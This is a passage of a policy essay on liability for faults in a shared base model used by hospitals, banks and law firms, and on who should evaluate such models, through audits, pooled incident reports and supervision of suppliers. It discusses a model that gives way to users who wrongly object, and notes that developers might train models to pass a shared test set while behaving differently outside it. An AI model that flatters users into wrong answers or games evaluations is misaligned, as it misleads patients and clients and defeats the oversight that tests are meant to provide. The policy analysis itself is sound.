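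Liability caps limit what one company can recover from another. Vendor contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees, according to the opinion article in American Banker. Suppose a court awards the patient €800,000, and the builder pays it all and asks M's developer for half. If the builder pays €40,000 a year for access to M and the cap applies, the builder recovers at most €40,000 and bears at least €760,000, even if M was mainly at fault.

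Developers have often promised to indemnify business customers (cover their losses) for copyright claims over a model's output, but this would not help a builder facing a claim from an injured patient. Customers may also have to indemnify the developer for claims that arise from how they use the model. Firms further down the chain can shift risk too. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves its clients to bear losses caused by its AI agent.

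None of these terms can take away the patient's rights under the EU directive, which forbids contracts that limit or exclude liability to an injured person. The terms do affect how the companies divide the compensation afterwards, and they matter even more for pure economic loss, where a contract may be the only basis for a claim. For example, if the bank lost money on a bad loan because of M, it would first claim under its contract with the product builder.

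The builder's general liability insurance may not cover the loss, because since 1 January 2026 American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from these policies. American Banker also cites a report that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, but there were very few such suits in 2021, so the percentage is a poor measure of the size of the risk.

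A better reason for insurers to be cautious is that one fault could produce many claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 500 hospitals, each with a 1% chance a year of a €1 million claim over its triage product. If the claims are independent, the insurer should expect about five a year and will almost never see more than 12. If all 500 products run on M and fail together, the average is still five a year, but it comes from a 1% chance of 500 claims. The insurer would then need €500 million available instead of about €12 million. It could reduce this risk by asking each hospital which base model its product uses, though some hospitals may not know.

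### Why the origin of the fault matters so much

An EU patient who can show that the triage product was defective can recover damages from its builder without knowing where the fault began. To also recover damages from the base model's developer, the patient has to link the defect to that model. The patient may need this second claim if the builder is a small company that goes bankrupt, or if its insurance excludes AI.

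Under the directive, a component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the finished product's design or from instructions the product's manufacturer gave it. M's developer would cite the builder's instruction to reassure anxious patients. In the invented test described earlier, M backed down in 8 of 200 conversations without that instruction and in 30 with it. Another model backed down in 6 without the instruction and 9 with it.

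If the conversations that fail without the instruction also fail with it, removing the instruction would have prevented 22 of the product's 30 failures, or 73%. On a similar assumption, replacing M with the other model would have prevented 21, or 70%. For any one of the 30 patients, each company's contribution was therefore more likely than not necessary for the injury. A court that asked only what would have prevented the injury could hold both companies responsible.

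The developer would still say that M was not defective, because it failed in 4% of conversations without the instruction, compared with 3% for its rival. The patient could answer that an instruction to reassure people is foreseeable in a medical product, and that M performed unusually badly when given one. Neither side could make these arguments without running the whole test, which requires access to M and money for experts.

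The developer usually has the best access to this evidence. In the EU, disclosure and the presumptions partly offset the patient's disadvantage. An American patient can also demand documents once a lawsuit is under way, but first has to allege enough about M to keep the developer in the case. The law firm's client rarely needs this evidence, because the lawyer should have checked the deadline wherever the error began. This is another reason malpractice cases are unlikely to expose faults in base models.

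### Should the developer pay, or the firms that use the model?

A strong reason to hold the developer liable is that only the developer can retrain the base model. The developer may also know more about the model's faults, because it can compare complaints from thousands of products, while each builder sees only complaints about its own.

A single repair could also protect everyone who uses M. Suppose retraining M would cost €5 million, and 500 builders each expect to pay €50,000 in claims because of the fault. Together they would lose €25 million, so the repair is worth making. No builder would pay €5 million to avoid a €50,000 loss, but a developer that had to pay all the claims would make the repair.

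But if the developer earned little from medicine, it might find it cheaper to ban medical uses of M, which would deprive people of products that do more good than harm. Ramakrishnan makes a related argument against strict liability: a developer pays for the harm its model causes but doesn't collect most of the benefit to society, so it may hold back useful abilities. The developer could instead raise prices for everyone, and people who use M to write advertisements would then help pay for injuries caused by triage products.

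The first argument for making the builder pay is that it chose to offer advice on chest pain directly to patients and earns money from doing so. If it pays for the harm, the price of the triage product will reflect the danger of triage. The builder can also test M with its own instructions. That is a good reason to hold it responsible for the instruction to reassure patients, but a weaker reason to hold it responsible for a rare fault in M, which even 1,000 tests could easily miss.

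The main argument for making the deployer pay is that it can have a person review the model's output. The strength of that argument depends on what the reviewer can check. A lawyer can look up a deadline in minutes, so the law firm should pay when nobody does. The bank's committee can compare a memo's figures with the accounts, but it may not notice that M has changed a sound judgement to agree with an analyst. Nobody at the hospital reads the triage product's advice before the patient acts on it, so the hospital can supervise the product over time but can't prevent individual mistakes.

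For physical injuries, the EU lets the patient recover in full and leaves the companies to divide the cost. This seems better than making the patient work out which company was at fault. It would also give the developer a stronger reason to repair M, but the cap in the developer's contract leaves nearly all of the cost with the builder. For financial losses, the law firm's duties protect the client reasonably well, but the company that lost its order is not well protected and may never learn that an AI model wrote the memo.

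## Should anyone evaluate the base model on behalf of all sectors?

No public authority in the United States or Britain has the job of checking whether M gives sound advice to patients, bankers and lawyers. Each country has an institute that tests powerful models, but mainly for dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons. The EU's AI Office has the power to examine M, though lawyers can dispute whether ordinary bad advice counts as a systemic risk.

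Some researchers think a general test of M would reveal little, because only a particular use can be safe or unsafe. Others want one body to test M for everyone, or want to divide the work between levels. Financial regulators have begun to supervise the suppliers that many firms depend on.

### Testing only the uses

In a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that nobody can judge whether a model is safe without specifying how people will use it. Their main concern was misuse. A salesperson and a fraudster may ask a model for the same persuasive email, which gives it no way to distinguish them. The argument also applies to honest mistakes. A list of possible causes for a headache may help a doctor but mislead a frightened patient.

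Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. M has no single task, so testers can't be sure what to measure and can't expect to reproduce one another's results. Testing M alone is also an example of what they call the "framing trap", judging a system without considering the people and institutions around it. They criticize California's SB 1047 for this. The vetoed bill would have made developers assess, before release, whether a model could cause critical harm, but much of that harm depends on what other people later do with the model.

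Regulating one technology can also push companies toward alternatives that are no safer. Wang and colleagues describe how, after EU law regulated crops altered with recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be as risky or riskier. A rule that applied only above a certain amount of training computation could have a similar effect on AI developers.

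They propose that regulators trace the steps that lead to a harm and identify what normally stops it. Their example is biological weapons, where a person with a dangerous idea still needs materials and a laboratory. The method suits M's products too. If a patient gets the wrong dose of a prescription drug from M, a pharmacist can still catch the error, but nothing stops a patient who follows bad triage advice and stays at home. AI can also remove a barrier that a rule implicitly relied on. The effort of drafting used to limit how many court papers one person could file, but the ChatGPT user in the Nippon Life case produced more than 60.

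The difficulty with testing only uses is that M's tendency to give way appears in all three sectors, and no sector's testers can remove it. They might each find it and pay separately for the discovery, or each miss it. Wang and colleagues do accept rules aimed at the technology itself under three conditions:

- Rules about uses would be impractical.
- The harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology.
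- The benefits outweigh the costs.

They have in mind dangers such as engineered pandemics and fake sexual images of real people. A fault like M's probably wouldn't meet the first condition, because a device regulator can already refuse a triage product that backs down. They would probably tell the hospital that enough refusals will make M's developer repair the model. That is convincing for a common fault, but nobody can refuse a product over a rare fault until somebody has noticed it.

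### Testing the model once for everyone

Central evaluation would save money. Suppose writing and grading one good test conversation takes two hours of an expert's time, at €100 an hour. If 500 product builders each commission 200 conversations to see whether M backs down, they spend €20 million answering much the same question. One body could commission 600 conversations, covering medicine, lending and law, for €120,000. The builders would still have to test their own products, so they wouldn't save the whole €20 million, but they would know what to look for.

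A central tester could also compare the same behaviour across settings. If M backs down to patients, analysts and lawyers at similar rates, its training is more likely to be the cause than any one builder's software.

But a model can pass a central test and still fail in practice. In the invented test described earlier, M and its rival backed down about equally often (4% and 3%) without the builder's instruction to reassure patients. A tester would need about 5,300 conversations with each model for an 80% chance of telling those rates apart. With the instruction, the rates were 15% and 4.5%, and about 120 conversations with each would be enough. A tester who examined the models only without the instruction could run thousands of conversations and still conclude that they were equally good.

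This is a measured example of the framing trap, and it has a partial remedy. The central tester could run M with a few instructions that builders commonly write, such as to reassure the user, keep answers short or defer to the professional. It wouldn't need to know anything about a particular product. It couldn't cover every instruction, so a builder with an unusual one would learn little from the results.

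### What the national institutes test

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) seems the natural candidate to run such tests. *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a ministerial statement to Parliament on 12 October (Narayan, 2026), reports that it has more than 100 technical specialists. At the time, they were testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and the government had been negotiating to keep their pre-release access to models.

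AISI's stated priorities are cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse and risks from autonomous systems. They don't include the quality of models' work in medicine, finance or law. AISI says it can't publish the full scope of its methods and research objectives, so it may do some relevant work, but nobody should count on it to test how well M performs in patient care.

Demographic bias is more clearly outside its remit. When the UK government changed the institute's name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In a written statement to Parliament, the technology secretary said his department dealt with bias in other ways, including through the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of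 the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, said he was "deeply concerned" by the change.

The narrow remit, like the developers' focus on weapons and hacking, is defensible because hospitals and banks can't test for those risks themselves. Bias is harder to leave to each sector. A hospital can check whether a model treats some of its patients differently, but only a tester who works across sectors can check whether the same model also treats some borrowers differently.

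AISI also lacks the powers that a central evaluator would want. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that AISI is not a regulator and depends on developers' cooperation. That cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The report lists ten gaps in British AI safety rules, including the lack of statutory access to models, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop a model's deployment.

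The government has started to fill some of these gaps, though mainly for security. Narayan said it was considering how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could help identify near misses and reduce AI risks that run across organisations. *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* (Telecompaper) reports that on 19 October the government tabled an amendment meant to help it find out how AI cyber incidents happen, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a clause, tabled at about the same time, that would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Even if Parliament passes these powers, a cyber security bill is an awkward basis for investigating other kinds of failure, such as bad credit memos.

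The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has a similar focus. The US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025 and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI makes voluntary testing agreements with developers. The FDA and the bank supervisors remain responsible for their own sectors, and neither tests M for the other.

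Ministers could widen an institute's remit, but it would also need staff with different expertise. The NOHARM study of medical advice needed 29 physicians to rate the possible actions in just 100 cases. An institute with 100 or so technical specialists would have to borrow doctors, lenders and lawyers, and would risk drawing staff away from dangers that nobody else is equipped to test for. Wang and colleagues warn that each field has its own experts, vocabulary and tolerance for risk. A single policy for all fields could leave out the people who know each problem best.

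### Dividing the work between levels

*Auditing large language models* (Jakob Mökander and colleagues, 2023) proposes three layers of audit. A governance audit examines how the developer organises its work, including how it manages risk. A model audit tests the model after training and before release. An application audit examines a product built on the model, and continues once people are using it. The results of each audit inform the others.

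For M, the governance auditors might check whether anyone at the developer is assigned to look for faults that affect professional users. The model audit would measure how often M gives way, and the application audit would repeat the measurement with the triage product's instructions. If the product fails far more often than the model, the auditors have found a bad combination of model and instructions, and they can include similar instructions in the next model audit.

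NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, took a compatible view in 2024. It wanted the federal government to build capacity to deal with AI risks across sectors, which could include keeping registries of high-risk deployments, adverse incidents and audits. A registry of audits would help auditors pass results to one another, which is the weakest part of a layered system.

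Coglianese and Crum support several kinds of rules for a different reason. Models vary in design, and people use them for different purposes that cause different problems, so no single detailed rule can fit them all. They also doubt that performance standards or liability will be the main means of control, because regulators would struggle to monitor and enforce them. They prefer management-based regulation, in which the law requires a firm to look for its own risks and manage them, and a regulator checks that it does.

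Such a rule would require M's developer to look for faults such as backing down, decide what to do about them and keep records. The triage product's builder would have to do the same for its product. No law would set a maximum rate at which M may back down. This approach suits a technology that changes every few months, because a good plan can remain useful across several versions of M.

Under this approach, a developer can still write an impressive plan and carry it out badly. It might also leave out medical advice because it considers that the builders' responsibility. To challenge that decision, an inspector would need to understand M about as well as the developer's staff do. Coglianese and Crum accept that regulators would need ample resources and top talent, which means competing with AI companies for staff.

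Layered audits can also miss a fault that none of them fully covers. A model auditor might see M back down in 4% of conversations, note that its rival does so about as often, and pass the model. If the triage product's auditor tests only calm patients who accept its advice, the product will pass too. Sharing results would have helped only if an auditor had been suspicious enough to report the 4%. Still, three audits that share results are more likely to catch the problem than three sector tests that don't.

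### Supervising the supplier

Finance already has a way to regulate non-bank companies that banks can't do without. In October 2025 a cloud outage affected many financial firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. Each firm could have managed its own contracts properly and still lost service at the same time as the others. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, justifies the British regime on the grounds that "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system" (FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*).

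Under a 2023 law, the UK Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten financial stability or confidence. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA then jointly oversee the supplier. They can gather information, assess its resilience, and make and enforce rules for it, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. The supplier must test itself against disruptive scenarios, assess its own compliance, and report incidents in stages to regulators and affected firms. Regulators can also call for an outside expert review, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*.

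The Treasury had designated nine suppliers by 17 November 2026:

| Date | Suppliers |
|---|---|
| 13 July | The cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle |
| 17 November | BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 |

None of the nine mainly develops AI models, though Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop models as well as running cloud platforms. Banks can also use other companies' models through those platforms. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, reports that oversight covers only specific systemic services provided by each supplier. The announcements don't list those services, so it is unclear whether they include access to a general-purpose model.

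The EU has similar rules in its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). European supervisors can inspect a critical supplier, demand information from it and issue recommendations. If the supplier ignores the recommendations, national authorities can, as a last resort, require financial firms to suspend its services. The supervisors have designated 19 companies as critical. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* names eight of them, including cloud, data and telecommunications companies but no specialist AI developer.

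In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. After the first four designations, the committee suggested that the government might need to designate specific AI firms as use of AI grows, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026). HM Treasury (2024) expects to spend about six months on each recommendation from the regulators. An AI developer could therefore be designated by the end of December only if the regulators had recommended it around the middle of the year, or if the Treasury moved unusually fast.

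The case for designation grows as banks buy more AI from outside suppliers. A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found that 53% of financial firms' high-materiality systems, those that matter most to them, used AI from outside suppliers (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). The figure doesn't show how many of those systems use a general-purpose model, or how many share the same one.

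Critical-supplier rules address whether a service keeps working, but M can keep working while giving bad answers. During the server faults of 2025, Claude kept replying to users, but some of its replies were worse. A resilience test that measures how quickly M recovers from an outage would not detect worse replies, or that M gives in when an analyst disagrees with it.

Supporters could answer that the regulators can write new rules for designated suppliers. For example, the regulators might treat a prolonged fall in the quality of answers as a disruption and make M's developer rehearse its response to a faulty update. That seems reasonable for sudden faults, which resemble an outage. It is harder to justify for a tendency that M has had since its first release, because no service has been disrupted. The hospital and the law firm would also gain less than the bank, since the duty to report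 incidents covers financial firms.

The alternative is to bring models inside the FCA's perimeter, which the Mills Review suggested the FCA consider. The Next Web's *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly* notes that this would be difficult in practice because a handful of American companies outside the FCA's control build the largest models. Designation has an advantage here because it can start with a supplier's British or European subsidiary.

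### Firms that change the model

A central evaluation covers M as its developer supplies it, but builders can alter it afterwards. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, consider what to do about companies and individuals that fine-tune or otherwise modify someone else's model. There are many of them. The model-sharing site Hugging Face held more than 900,000 models, many apparently modified versions of others. The number of organisations using Microsoft's service for accessing and modifying OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023.

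Modifying a model after its main training is also cheap. In one study that Williams and colleagues cite, fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and most of the techniques examined raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have.

Governments have at least three options for dealing with harmful changes to a model. They could regulate the firms that modify models, which would let a regulator act directly against a dangerous change but could overwhelm both small companies and the regulator. They could require the original developer to guard against harmful changes, for instance by restricting what customers may do, though this works poorly once the weights are public. Or they could rely on negligence law and voluntary guidance, which are cheap but may leave an injured person unable to prove who was careless.

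Williams and colleagues would start with guidance and with duties on the original developer. If experience showed a need, they would later add duties for a small group of firms that modify models the law already regulates. These duties would apply only to a firm that had knowingly weakened a model's safeguards in a significant way, or had some other reason to think that its change created an unacceptable risk. The firm would have to register the change and show that the modified model was safe enough.

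The builder of the triage product based on M would probably escape this duty, because it saw its instruction to reassure patients as good manners, not as a weakening of safeguards. But if M's documentation warned that such instructions make the model back down, that could give the builder reason to believe its change was risky, and it would find it harder to plead ignorance. So the builder's duty depends on what someone has already found out about M and documented.

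The study draws on other industries to show how this might work. In aviation, a company that modifies a certified aircraft needs a supplemental type certificate. The regulator approves both the new part and its effect on the original design, and treats minor changes more lightly than major ones. M and its instruction should likewise be assessed together, since neither was especially dangerous alone. American makers of food additives must supply directions for safe use so that the next manufacturer doesn't exceed the limits. M's developer could supply similar directions for instructions and fine-tuning.

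The comparison with aircraft fails in one respect, because a supplemental certificate adds to the original aircraft's certificate, and nobody has certified M for medicine, lending or law. Until an organization has tested the base model, a builder has no approved starting point from which to measure its change. For this reason, Williams and colleagues say that major modifications might need fresh approval if models needed approval to begin with.

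### Four ways to share the work

Regulators could share some evaluation of M without creating a new authority or settling every argument about levels. Four designs differ in what they cost, what access they need and what they would catch:

| Design | Cost | Access needed | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared test set | Moderate, because experts must keep writing new cases | The same API that customers use | Faults that testers already suspect | Faults with rare triggers or unusual instructions |
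| Pooled incident reports | Low for each report, plus staff to compare them | The name and version of the model in each product | Faults that nobody thought to test for | Errors that nobody noticed, such as omissions |
| Common model file | Low for regulators, moderate for the developer | The developer's own records | Faults the developer knows about | Faults it has not found or not disclosed |
| Joint inspection | High | Staff, server logs, saved versions and perhaps weights | The cause of a known fault, and poor testing by the developer | Whatever the inspectors don't think to examine |

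A shared test set is the easiest option to start, because it needs no new legal power. Device regulators, bank supervisors and bar associations could each contribute cases in which a user wrongly objects, and a public institute or a university could run them on every major model. Developers would soon train their models for the test, because the results would affect sales. The organisers would have to keep the cases private and replace them often, or M might learn to keep its correct answers only in conversations that resemble the test cases.

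Pooled reports are better for detecting unexpected failures. Suppose 20% of products use M, and regulators in all sectors together receive 100 reports in a year of products changing a correct answer after an objection. If M were no worse than other models, about 20 of those reports should concern products built on it. If 35 did, chance would be very unlikely to explain the excess. A device regulator that had received only ten of the reports might see three or four involving M instead of the expected two, and could reasonably attribute the difference to chance.

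For this to work, firms would have to know which model they use. Williams and colleagues describe how EU food law requires every business to be able to identify who supplied a food and which businesses it supplied in turn, so that officials can trace a contaminated ingredient back to its source and forward to every product that contains it. With similar records for AI, an investigator could trace a fault in the hospital's triage product to M, then identify the bank and the law firm as other users of M. At first, the reports would need only the model, the version, the date and the kind of error, so they could leave out patients' words and clients' secrets.

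A common model file would extend the FDA's idea of a confidential master file to regulators in other sectors, so a bank supervisor could read about a weakness first found in medicine. But a developer that had never tested M on patients would have no such weaknesses to report. The file would therefore work better alongside a duty of the kind Coglianese and Crum favour, which would require the developer to look for weaknesses.

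Of the four designs, only joint inspection could trace M's habit to a stage of its training, or show that a server fault had spoiled a week of answers. It is also the most intrusive and expensive, so regulators would do best to save it for a model already under suspicion because of reports or tests. British financial regulators will have some practice at it, since three of them now oversee critical suppliers together. Adding the medicines regulator to them would probably take new legislation, because the current regime is meant to protect the financial system.

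Pooled reporting looks like the best first step because it costs little and doesn't require anyone to predict the fault. Regulators could begin by adding two questions to their existing incident forms, asking which base model the product used and which version. Many firms would have to ask their suppliers for the answers.
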